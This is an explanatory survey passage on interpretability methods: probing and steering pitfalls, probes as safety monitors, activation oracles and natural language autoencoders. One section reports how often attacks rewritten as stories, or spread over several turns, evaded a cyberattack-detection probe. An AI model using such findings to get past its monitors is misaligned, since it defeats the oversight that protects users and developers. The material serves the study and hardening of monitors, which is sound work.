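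A researcher looking for a "language direction" tries the diagonal, which weights both coordinates equally. A probe along the diagonal separates French from English perfectly. Patching along it moves a French state from (1, 0) to (0, −1). This is halfway to the English state, (−1, 0), in the first coordinate, but it also changes the second coordinate to −1, which switches the output to English. The probe and the patch both succeed, although neither coordinate influences the output in normal operation. A space of 4,096 dimensions has far more such combinations, and a search for the direction with the largest effect will tend to find them.

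Large steering vectors cause a related problem. If the variance of hidden states is spread evenly over 400 directions, the typical variation along each one is a twentieth of the hidden state's length. Adding a vector half as long as the hidden state then moves it ten standard deviations along one direction, far from anything that occurred in training. Any resulting change in behavior may have little to do with how the model normally works. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the transformer's architecture gives no reason to expect steering to work, and that researchers should judge it by its results.

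Comparing the effect with that of a random direction is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters, so it will usually have less effect than a chosen one. A more convincing test would use directions that separate other properties equally well, and would check that the patched states look like ordinary ones. In the example above, the second coordinate of −1 would have revealed the problem.

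### Probes as monitors

A probe can be useful as a monitor even if nobody has shown that the model uses the information it finds. A probe that flags dangerous requests only has to keep working on new text, and it takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the hidden states. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes made about as few errors as a separate language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into use.

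Researchers often probe middle layers, but a probe may find the information only in other layers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes on the last token of the prompt worked best at middle to late layers in five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were close to chance in the rest. For that model, the study also averages the probe's score over all tokens. A researcher who had tried only the last token at a middle layer might have concluded that the information was missing.

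When many probe settings are tried, the best one can score well by chance. The code-security study searched over every layer, four ways of combining tokens and three strengths of weight decay, which makes 384 combinations for a 32-layer model. If every combination guessed at random, independently of the others, the best would still score about 62% on 152 samples. The study chose its settings by cross-validation and reported accuracy on separate samples.

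#### Combining tokens

A prompt has one hidden state per token, and a monitor has to turn them into a single decision. Averaging the probe's scores across tokens works poorly on long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and 100 of them belong to an attack and score +10 each, while the rest score −0.1 each. The average is about −0.1, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score avoids this but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, about 59% of harmless prompts of this length will set off the alarm.

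Kramár and colleagues found both problems in practice. They trained most of their probes on short prompts only and tested them on prompts padded with up to about a million tokens of computer code:

| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
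| MultiMax probe (highest-scoring tokens) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe, highest window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The ten-token window is a compromise between relying on a single token, which may be a stray, and using all of a long prompt, which can dilute the signal. It did nearly as well as training on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) also found that the reliable signal for a concept is concentrated in the few tokens that score highest.

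#### New kinds of text

Real prompts differ from training data in more than length. The ten-token probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to get past the monitor, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. No single method was best on every kind of text. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide.

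*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply rotates the hidden state at the changed token, and that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe that reads only one position is therefore most vulnerable to a typo at or just before that position.

Numerical precision had little effect on the probes themselves. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a probe trained on prompts at one batch size and precision also works at others. A model's generated text is less stable. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token a quarter of the outputs differed. Because the text differs, a probe that monitors the model's output can give different results for the same request.

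Some probes transfer to new conditions. In *Legible Failures*, a probe trained once and then frozen detected a model's errors better than the model's own confidence did. It kept an average advantage of 0.100 when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. When two of these changed at once, it kept an advantage in five of six models.

#### Sparse autoencoder features

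Researchers have also trained probes on the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, instead of on the hidden state. The autoencoder computes these features from the hidden state, so they can't contain more information than it does, and they lose whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. They could still make a concept easier to find from few examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes two earlier studies. In one, feature probes sometimes did better on a synthetic bioweapons dataset when they combined several tokens, and the other reported a general advantage. The paper's own experiments found no consistent advantage over well-chosen ordinary probes. Researchers can still look through features without knowing in advance what to search for, whereas a probe needs labels.

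### Turning hidden states into sentences

Two newer methods feed a hidden state to a language model, which describes it in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a copy of the model being studied to answer questions about hidden states. The prompt contains a question, the layer number and placeholder tokens, and the method adds the hidden states to the copy's own vectors at the placeholders. The training tasks have known answers and include predicting nearby words, classifying the text and answering questions about hidden instructions.

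An oracle is a very powerful probe, so the argument of Pimentel and colleagues applies fully to it. If the hidden state identifies the text, the oracle may work out an answer that the original model never computed. It may also answer from its own general knowledge. One check is to ask the same question with a hidden state from a different text, because an answer that doesn't change didn't come from the hidden state.

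Failures are just as hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles that fail to report certain concepts present in the hidden state. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answers don't indicate its confidence, and cites an evaluation in which about half of the free-text answers were too general to check.

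#### From vector to text and back

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes training two models together. The verbalizer writes a description of a hidden state, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the hidden state from that description alone. Both first learn from another model's summaries of the input text. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

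The reconstruction accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states after the first stage, and 60% to 80% by the end of training. The remaining variance can include details that matter, since two texts may differ in one important fact and still have very similar vectors. A 200-token description also carries only about 720 bits, at the 3.6 bits per token that Tarasov and colleagues measured in book passages. The hidden state after a 1,000-token passage can identify the whole passage, which carries about 3,600 bits.

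The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

In another test, the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state at the end of the previous line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbits in the description with mice, put both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so this direction can influence the rhyme. The test has the same limits as other steering experiments.

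#### Invented details

Many of the specific claims in these descriptions are false, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right. For example, a description might correctly mention a royal dynasty but name a king who doesn't appear in the text. They also found that claims repeated at several neighboring tokens are more reliable.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model compared each claim in the descriptions with the original text and found that 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text stated that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

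The descriptions were still informative. Using only the description, a judge model correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties. It also picked the text's true continuation out of ten options 97% to 99% of the time. The share of unsupported claims overstates the error rate, because a correct statement about what the model plans to write next counts as unsupported if the text so far doesn't imply it.

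Lek and colleagues then trained three autoencoders themselves. As the reconstructions improved, an index combining unsupported claims and writing defects also rose. This can happen because the training reward depends only on whether the description helps the reconstructor. An invented name may help if the two models have come to associate it with some feature of the vector. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed hidden states about equally well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true.

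A description can also add true information without increasing the reward. Suppose a vector is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this to "north or south" provides one bit, but the two remaining directions still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer than before and the reward doesn't increase. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to measure how much a description helps remove noise from the vector, so that the extra bit counts. With the new reward, the descriptions remained useful and unsupported claims increased less during training.
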